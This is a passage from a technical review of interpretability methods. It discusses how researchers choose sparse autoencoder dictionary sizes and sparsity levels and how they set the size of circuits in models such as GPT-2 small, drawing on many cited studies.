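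Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, so this result is encouraging. But it is one small experiment at one tolerance, and the evidence that strokes are the better features comes from looking at them. The entropy in step 4 also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which matter more here than for GPT-2. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number each latent adds 0.065 bits per image, or 65 bits for every thousand latents. Counting these bits would favour narrower SAEs. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the researcher has to train many SAEs and discard all but one.

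### When splitting a latent shortens the description

Description length and L0 can lead to different choices about feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a small example with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature and activates both when the features occur together. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and the combination, so at most one is active at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

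A latent that fires with probability p costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. If they are strongly related, they might do so on 8%.

| A and B together | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.954 bits, L0 = 0.19 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.685 bits, L0 = 0.12 |

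L0 is lower with three latents in both cases, so a researcher who minimised L0 would always split. Description length favours splitting only in the second case. With these frequencies, it starts to favour splitting when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, two and a half times the rate expected by chance. Many pairs of concepts in real text are probably related at least that strongly, so using description length would limit splitting without preventing it.

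We can use the same calculation to choose between one feature and two identical features that each occur half as often, even though both options fit the data equally well. If the single feature occurs on 10% of tokens, one latent requires H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per token, while two duplicates that take turns require 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits, so one latent gives the shorter description.

These differences come from coding every latent separately. Both dictionaries in the table distinguish the same four situations: A alone, B alone, both and neither. A code for the four situations as a whole would need 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second, whichever dictionary the sender used. The total description lengths would then differ only in the bits needed to describe each dictionary, which would always be fewer with two latents. So the advice to split when features are strongly related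 depends on coding, and understanding, each latent on its own.

Some codes lie between these two extremes. Every bird is an animal, so a sender could first say whether "animal" is active and mention "bird" only if it is. An ordinary SAE would be more likely to learn one latent for birds and another for all other animals, with the two never active together. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the separate latents take 0.573 bits and the hierarchy takes 0.569, even though the hierarchy has a higher L0 (0.15 rather than 0.10). Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter and recommend SAEs with this structure, though the saving in this example is less than 1%.

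### Blocks of directions

SAEs are built on the assumption that each concept is a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several. For example, the vision network InceptionV1 detects curves at every orientation, and SAEs trained on it use many latents that each cover a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of b directions that switch on and off together. A block's strength shows how strongly its concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. A single block covered all the curve orientations.

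Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, as do wider dictionaries and more active blocks, so reconstruction error can't determine the block size. Fel and colleagues use description length instead, with a code in four parts:

bits per activation = which blocks are active + the values inside them + the residual + the dictionary's share.

If k of G blocks are active, the first part is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k blocks from G. Blocks save the most bits in this part. With 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes 164 bits. An ordinary SAE with the same number of directions would need 497 bits to name 48 active directions out of 24,576. But the block code has to send all three values for every active block, even when fewer would do.

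Encoding the values and the residual takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits for each direction with variance σ², and no bits where σ² is less than the permitted distortion δ. Fel and colleagues used a smoothed version of this formula in their calculations. The message includes the residual, as it did for Ramírez and Sapiro, but only down to the level of detail set by δ.

To choose δ, Fel and colleagues measured how much they could distort the activations of DINOv3, a vision network, before performance suffered. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and fed them to simple classifiers trained on the intact activations. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the share of variance preserved, R², fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These R² values correspond to distortions of 20% and 10%.

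Linking the tolerance to a task makes it much less arbitrary. But the floors apply to rounding errors, which affect every activation a little, whereas a dictionary's error can fall mostly on one rare concept.

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries, in three designs, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. At a distortion of 20%, the clearest results came from a design that keeps the directions in each block at right angles to each other. For every number of blocks and every level of sparsity, its description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions. The best size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew. In a design without this constraint, the best size was one to three directions. A block of one direction is an ordinary latent, so blocks did not help in every setting. Fel and colleagues say that description length changes little near the best size, and they trust the general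 advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

They also measured how many dimensions the blocks used. The average block used about three by stable rank, even when 16 were available. Effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, was about 10 out of 16 for two of the three designs. Artificial data provide firmer evidence for blocks in general. When Fel and colleagues added together known shapes such as circles and spheres, a block typically recovered 93–97% of the variance of the matching shape, while a latent of an ordinary SAE recovered 53%.

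### A penalty for each entry used

Description length requires the researcher to train many dictionaries and compare them afterwards. Another option is to put a charge for dictionary size into the training itself. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, minimise

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of all activations) + λ₂ × (sum of each entry's highest activation).

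The λ₁ term is the usual sparsity penalty. The λ₂ term penalizes each entry once, according to its peak activation, so it approximates a count of the entries in use. An entry that never fires adds nothing to this term, and an entry that peaks at 0.8 adds the same amount whether it reaches that value on one image patch or a thousand.

The charge therefore falls hardest on rare entries. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing an unnecessary entry improves the total if

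λ₁ + λ₂ × (peak activation / summed activation) > 2η,

where η limits how closely the entry matches the error that the other entries leave. With their values of λ₁ = 1.31 and λ₂ = 1, the left-hand side is 2.31 for an entry that fires once and about 1.31 for one that fires equally strongly on a thousand patches. Zhao and colleagues regard rarely used entries as probable noise. That may be right for image patches, but in a language model a latent that fires rarely could represent a real and important concept.

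In a test on 2,000 image patches, their method used 19 of 128 dictionary entries and had an error of 0.099. A common type of SAE used 61 entries and had an error of 0.104, but trained about 14 times as fast. Repeated runs on a larger sample showed that the difference in error was well within normal variation, so the main gain was the smaller dictionary. They also applied the method to the image tokens that the vision–language model LLaVA-1.5 passes to its language model. Compressing these tokens eightfold lowered accuracy on one question-answering test from 78.5% to 76.9%.

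Zhao and colleagues count an entry as in use only if its peak exceeds a threshold, so the count depends on the threshold chosen. The count also depends on the amount of data, because a peak can rise but not fall as data are added. Under the probability model behind their method, about 27 of 128 entries would have peaks above a threshold of 0.98 on 2,000 patches, and 116 would on 20,000.

Zhao and colleagues estimate λ₁ from the data, and a search over many settings found almost the same optimum (1.33). But they assume a noise variance of 1 in their derivation, and a different variance would rescale both penalties. Fel and colleagues similarly derive a penalty for activating a block, which is also proportional to the noise variance. As with BIC, the choice of noise variance therefore sets the penalty.

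### Tolerance, precision and the family of codes

A researcher cannot use description length to decide how much error to accept. At the start of this section, doubling GPT-2's dictionary was worthwhile because it shortened the description of the error by 97 bits. If the researcher accepts an error of 7% and leaves it out of the description, that reduction no longer counts. Doubling the dictionary is then worthwhile only if it lowers the number of active latents needed for the same error from 65 to 62 or fewer.

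Numerical precision can also change which dictionary has the shorter description. Suppose two SAEs have the same error, one with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and the other with 60 out of 100,000. At 7 bits per value, the narrower SAE has the shorter description, at 1,405 bits against 1,417. At 16 bits per value, the wider SAE does, at 1,957 bits against 1,990, because it has fewer values to send. The procedure for MDL-SAEs ties precision to the tolerance, so a researcher who chooses the tolerance in effect chooses the precision too.

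It is harder to choose the family of codes by measurement. Coding latents separately, in a hierarchy or in blocks gives different lengths for the same activations, and each family allows short descriptions of a different kind of structure. A code that exploited every dependence between latents would be shorter than any of these, but nobody could read it, so picking the family with the shortest code would not solve the problem. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out such codes by requiring independent additivity, because people can hold only a limited number of concepts in mind at once.

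## How dictionary size is set in practice

Researchers rarely choose a dictionary by description length. They usually set its size, D, based on a compute budget or the layer's width, then adjust the SAE until L0 is near a target.

### Compute budgets and scaling laws

The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so on a fixed compute budget a wider dictionary gets fewer training steps. Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on a four-layer language model with many combinations of width and training length, and found the combination with the lowest loss at each budget (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). They could then extrapolate from small budgets to large ones.

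The loss was squared error plus 5 times the total activity of the latents. This method cannot determine whether 5 is the right weight, because losses with different weights are not comparable. Anthropic chose the weights that gave the most useful latents for later analysis. The weight makes a large difference, even when every dictionary has 131,072 latents:

| Weight on activity | L0 | Normalised squared error |
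|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 |

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with exactly k active latents per token on the activations of GPT-4. Their largest had 16 million latents and saw 40 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the error:

error ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln D − 0.042 ln k ln D) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The error here is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and the second term is the part that stays however large D becomes. The formula gives these values:

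| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary 19 times wider.

Scaling laws like these help a laboratory spend its budget well, but they don't specify a width at which to stop. A laboratory with more computers would get a larger explanation. Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because an SAE's error does not measure the quality of its latents, whereas a language model's loss measures what its developers want from it. A wider dictionary can also reach a low error more easily. They also tried training each SAE until it stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as D^0.6, so doubling the width roughly tripled the computation.

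### Multiples of the layer width

A method that needs less compute is to set D to a fixed multiple of the number of neurons in the layer, then try several sparsity penalties and keep the one that gives an L0 closest to a target. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used latents to detect and describe failures of networks that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. They set D to four times the layer width and aimed for an L0 of 50. For OpenVLA, which has 4,096 neurons in each layer, this gave 16,384 latents. On one set of tasks, about 50 were active at a time, and the SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained when the robot started from new positions.

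The target of 50 active latents did not suit every network. On π0.5, another robot-control model, the penalty that came closest to it produced SAEs that did worse than guessing the average activation at four of the six sites tested in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues therefore set the penalty separately for the two parts of the model, which left 66 of 8,192 latents active in one part and 125 of 4,096 in the other. For a third model, they aimed for about 80.

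They explain that the dictionary should be several times wider than the layer because most activations come from image patches, and the extra width leaves latents for words and actions. This reasoning doesn't explain the choice of four, and 50 also appears to be a convention. On π0.5, however, an alarm built on the latents detected failures as well as one built on the full activations, with half as many false alarms. Four times the width was therefore enough for their purpose, although another multiple might have been better.

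### Why the frontier cannot choose a size

Researchers who compare several sizes often plot error against L0 and prefer the SAEs on the Pareto frontier, those that no other SAE beats on both measures. But a wider dictionary lowers the error even on random noise, so the frontier improves whether or not the added latents represent concepts. The extreme case is the dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, which has a latent for every possible activation, an L0 of 1 and no error.

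Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, found that the usual training objective leads to a similar result. As the dictionary widens, the best solution divides the data more and more finely, until each ray (a set of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in strength) has its own latent. The argument is exact only for dictionaries with about N²/2 latents for N activations, far more than any real SAE has, but it suggests that splitting will continue as dictionaries grow.

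Because of this problem, Gao and colleagues also judged their SAEs on other tests. They measured the damage to the network's predictions, checked whether single latents matched 61 known concepts, looked for short descriptions of the latents, and counted how many outputs changed when they removed one. Wider dictionaries generally did better on these tests, but the results for L0, the number of active latents, were mixed. With more active latents, each latent was harder to describe by the word patterns that activate it, but removing one affected fewer outputs. The match with known concepts improved at first and then got worse.

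### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary also changes the latents that a smaller one had. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. If the split is complete, no latent represents base64 in general.

Absorption is a partial split that is harder to notice. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of 30 to 10,000 latents on a small language model that writes children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". The SAE with 1,000 latents had a similar latent that did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

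Simple arithmetic shows why training produces this gap. Suppose the network represents "female" and "Lily" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "Lily" activates both.

- With one latent for each direction, both fire at strength 1. L0 is 2 and the total activity is 2.
- With a special latent that points halfway between the two directions, only that latent has to fire, at strength 1.41. L0 is 1 and the total activity is 1.41.

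Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so any penalty on activity or L0 favours the second. Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another particular latent is active. A "Lily" latent that fires only alongside a "female" latent breaks this rule.

Splitting and absorption are therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. They also leave something unexplained that FVU does not measure. Someone using the "female" latent to find every mention of a girl would miss Lily, even though the SAE reconstructs her name perfectly.

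### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Splitting would be less of a problem if dictionaries eventually converged on one set of latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether they do in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be broken down further.

To test completeness, they "stitched" SAEs together by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowered the smaller SAE's error, the latent contributed something new. If the error rose, the latent duplicated what the smaller SAE already had, and they swapped it with its counterparts there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In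 GPT-2 small, they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Leask and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 768 latents with one that had 1,536, and found 657 new latents in the larger one. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than at other times, while the larger SAE's was 13% higher. They continued up to 12,288 latents, adding the new latents and swapping the others. On average, both adding and swapping lowered the error. So the smaller dictionaries were missing information, and the larger ones also represented differently the information that the smaller ones already had.

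Some of the larger SAE's latents each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAE's latents were combinations. To take them apart, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", whose inputs are the directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

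The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones consist of combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and one with a different width or sparsity might have divided the Einstein latent differently. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that training ever larger SAEs will eventually reveal the one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task, but they give no rule for predicting which width that will be.

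### When L0 is wrong

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0, unlike width, has a correct value. They start with artificial data, where they know how many features are active.

In a simple example, two features, A and B, are at right angles. Only A is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. An active feature has strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. A latent that represents A correctly has no error when A is alone but misses B when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. A latent that mixes A and B in a 60:40 ratio gets both cases slightly wrong, but its average squared error is 0.15, so training favours it. If the features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one can acquire a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent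 for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

They repeated the experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, in 100 dimensions. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. One with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others together. In one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. Yet this last SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 when limited to the same L0. A researcher who chose between the two on a plot of error against L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

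In a real network, nobody knows the true number of active features, but mixing should be detectable, because when many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, they point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply. In a benchmark of over 100 tasks, SAEs with an L0 of around 200 were also best at detecting known concepts with a few latents. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

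This is fairly good evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse, but it does not establish a single correct L0. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. With a different type of SAE, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of 250–300. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so the best value may differ between latents.

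A higher L0 also makes an explanation longer. With 200 active latents per token, a reader has four times as many to consider as with 50. The L0 that gives the cleanest latents may therefore be too high for anyone who wants to read the whole explanation.

### Training several widths at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, avoid settling on a single width. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes. They train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from the first m latents alone, for every size m in the series, and add up the squared errors:

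loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² + a term that revives unused latents,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

The "Lily" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "female" but not for "Lily". On the word "Lily", that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the "female" latent fires and 2 if it does not. The loss is therefore higher when "female" fails to fire, even if a later latent could make up for it. When "female" does fire, the later latent only has to represent what is specific to Lily.

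On artificial data with a known hierarchy of features, an ordinary SAE's general latent was inactive whenever a specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones with the same L0. Their performance at detecting and removing concepts also held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. Choosing the total width is therefore less risky with Matryoshka SAEs.

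Bussmann and colleagues report that nested dictionaries reconstruct slightly worse than an ordinary SAE at the same L0 and take somewhat longer to train, depending on how many dictionaries are nested. The worse reconstruction may be acceptable, since part of the ordinary SAE's advantage comes from absorption.

The researcher still has to choose the total width, L0 and the sizes of the nested dictionaries. One set-up with 65,536 latents in total has nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. These sizes affect which concepts count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

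### Whether the same latents come back

Researchers could prefer the dictionary sizes at which most latents recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. Latents that reflect the network itself should appear both times. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how recurrence depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and paired their latents one to one with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They did the pairing twice, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings agree, and a close match if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 in both. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B,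 the results were:

| Training tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Latents with a close match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Training on far less data gave reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are reproducible. When a latent has no close match in the other run, its counterpart there can respond to unrelated text. In one pair, the latent in the smaller run responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and computer code.

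The overlap may be even lower for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement comes from the shared start.

Unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues, as cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that such latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them occupy the same few dimensions in each run. The SAE would then be finding the same region each time but dividing it differently. The robot study is consistent with this. Between two random starts, 81–83% of the named OpenVLA latents recurred, although only 73% of these kept the same name.

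Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable by changing their design. They call an SAE identifiable if, given unlimited data, independent training runs would produce nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents on each input. They made three changes, one after another. They allowed latents to take negative values, added a penalty that keeps latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. (The last column is calculated from the overlap they report.)

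| Design | Squared error | Similarity of matched latents | Active latents shared, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.81 | about 23 |
| Negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | about 31 |
| Also the direction penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | about 28 |
| Also the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | about 22 |

On artificial data made from a random dictionary, the complete design was almost perfectly stable, with a similarity of 0.999. On the real network, it had the lowest error of the four designs but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few entries from a fixed list. If so, there would be no single correct answer, even with a better encoder.

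Stability is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it is not enough to determine dictionary size. Principal components are the same in every run on the same data, even when they mean little, so a researcher who maximised stability might end up with a small and uninformative dictionary.

### Reconstruction and control

The most direct way to choose a size is to test each dictionary on its intended task. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, did this with AION-1, a network that estimates the properties of galaxies. One of its inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Shifting this map by 25 pixels typically changed the estimated brightness of a galaxy by 79%, although the image stayed the same. Kendiukhov looked for a direction that would restore the estimate when added to the network's activations,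 and measured the share of the lost brightness that it recovered.

The test covered 15 dictionaries, with 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 latents and 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. (At each width, the middle setting had three random starts.) Kendiukhov built a direction from the latents that responded most to the position of the map, and compared it with simpler methods using additions of the same size:

| Source of the direction | Brightness restored |
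|---|---|
| Random | 13% |
| SAE latents | 26–75%, median 52% |
| Difference between average activations | 64% |
| Principal components | 68–73% |

Only two of the 15 dictionaries beat the difference between averages, which takes a single subtraction to compute.

FVU did not predict which dictionaries would work. The dictionary with the lowest FVU, 0.023, restored 54% of the brightness. The most successful one restored 75%, though its FVU of 0.067 was worse than average and only about a tenth of its latents ever fired. It had 32,768 latents with 16 active, but its success is weak evidence for that size, because Kendiukhov trained only one dictionary at that setting and results could vary widely at the same setting. Three dictionaries with 2,048 latents and 32 active, which differed only in their random start, restored 63%, 64% and 46%. The best of the 15 dictionaries could therefore have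 done well partly by luck.

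## How many connections a circuit should keep

Researchers who explain a behaviour with a circuit also have to choose its size, usually by deciding how many connections to keep. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each token position separately). Drawn as a graph, it has 32,491 connections through which one component can affect a later one. Reported circuits for single behaviours range from 68 of these connections to 16,000.

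### How pruning works

Much of this research uses one task, called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Anna and Tom met at the station, Tom handed a ticket to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers measure success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Anna" minus its raw score for "Tom". They then find a circuit in four steps:

1. Write a second version of each prompt with the names changed, and record the activations for both versions.
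2. Score each connection by how much the logit difference changes when that connection carries its value from the second version.
3. Keep the connections with the highest scores.
4. Run the model on the original prompt while every other connection carries its value from the second version, and measure the logit difference again.

Step 2 requires a separate run of the model for each connection. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the scores together from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in each activation. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts. In step 4, some researchers fill the discarded connections with zeros or average activations instead. In each case the circuit has to work without the information those connections carried, whereas an attribution graph keeps the part it doesn't explain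 in error nodes.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. Suppose three connections add 3, 2 and −1 to the logit difference, which is otherwise zero. The network's logit difference is 4. A circuit with only the first connection has a faithfulness of 3/4, or 0.75. Adding the second raises it to 5/4, or 1.25, because the circuit now favours the right answer more strongly than the network does. Only the third connection, which works against the right answer, brings it to 1.

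### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, largely by hand. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Others use that information to steer the attention of "name mover" heads away from "Tom", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The researchers judged the circuit by three criteria, all based on F, the average logit difference.

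Faithfulness requires the performance gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the whole model M and the circuit C to be small. The model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to remain similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Wang and colleagues added this criterion because disabling all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, as eight "backup" heads took over their function. A circuit without the backups could be faithful and still fail to predict what the model does when its name movers are disabled. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

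Minimality requires that, for every head v in the circuit C, there is a set K of other heads such that removing v after K greatly changes the result F, making |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| large. Removing each head in this way changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. For some heads the change was only slightly larger than that, so a stricter threshold would have given a smaller circuit.

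Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two heads that work against the correct answer. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a score that differed from the model's by only 0.1 rather than 0.46, but it was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete. The errors from omitting helpful and harmful heads can cancel out, so a circuit can match the model's score more closely while leaving out more of what the model does.

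### A threshold for each connection

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the pruning. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from the altered prompt and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the connection permanently.

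The threshold is a penalty in the sense used for AIC and BIC. Deleting a connection lowers the sum

KL divergence + τ × number of connections

exactly when the divergence rises by less than τ. However, no statistical argument sets the value of τ. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of values and compared the results with circuits that people had already found by hand. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which belonged to the known circuit. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the measure of misfit and on the values substituted for deleted connections. In one case they also depended on the order in which the algorithm tried the connections.

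A threshold on each deletion only loosely limits the total error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC on Pythia language models. For the 160-million-parameter model, they set the threshold τ to 0.00063, and the algorithm deleted about 10,000 connections. If each deletion had raised the divergence by almost τ, the total would have been about 6.4, but it was 0.28.

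One group of researchers studied how models copy a token from an earlier sequence of random words. They had no known circuit to compare with for this task, so they tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 and found the Pareto frontier of circuit size and divergence. They chose one threshold from the frontier for each model. The chosen circuits kept between 2.6% and 32.9% of the connections, with divergences from 0.24 to 0.50. The largest model's circuit kept the smallest share of connections but had the highest divergence, so part of the difference in size comes from a looser standard of fit.

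The study's main test was whether a circuit found with common words also works on rare ones. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the results of that test by at most 5.5 percentage points, but it changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two or three. The choice of threshold therefore mattered little for the test's conclusion, but it would matter a great deal for estimating how many connections the task requires.

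Another approach is to fix the size in advance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits that keep 5% of a model's connections in its main tables and plots other sizes separately. For GPT-2 small, 5% is about 1,600 connections.

A circuit's stated size can also be misleading, because researchers may test a much larger circuit than the one they describe. Many test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

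### When the cut-off reverses a comparison

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared circuits in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both started from the same weights and were trained on the same billion tokens, but one version was trained adversarially. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the token vectors to worsen the model's predictions, and the model learns to predict well despite the changes. Both versions chose the right name on more than 99% of the test prompts.

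Elimadi used EAP-IG to rank the connections in each model and tested circuits of 16 sizes, from one connection to all 32,491. The table gives the size of the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
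| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a required faithfulness of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit. The two models tie at 80% and 85%, and at 95% the adversarially trained model's circuit is one-eighth as large as the standard model's. The order reverses because the standard model's faithfulness rises quickly at first and then almost stops rising. It is 87% with 1,000 connections and only 91% with 8,000. Raising the requirement from 90% to 92% would quadruple the size of its circuit, from 4,000 connections to 16,000.

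Elimadi argues that a set of connections with a faithfulness below 85% is not really a circuit, and that the adversarially trained model's circuits are therefore never larger. Its circuits are smaller at 90% and 95%, and the same difference appeared in the other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks and in a pair of models trained on different text. This is good evidence of a real difference between the models, although it comes from one task and one small network. But the 85% cutoff is a choice, and the models' circuits are the same size at that level.

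The size of the advantage also depends on whether every larger circuit in the ranking must stay above 95% too. The adversarially trained model reaches 97% with 2,000 connections, drops to 92% with 4,000 and recovers to 98% with 8,000. Under the stricter requirement, it would need 8,000 connections, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

Having fewer active latents did not guarantee a smaller circuit either. With SAEs of the same size and sparsity, the adversarially trained model had 26% fewer latents active at the relevant positions than the standard model, but its circuit needed as many connections at 80% and 85%, and more at 70%.

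### Scoring every size at once

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues created to compare methods of finding circuits, avoids choosing a cut-off. It measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the curve with two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

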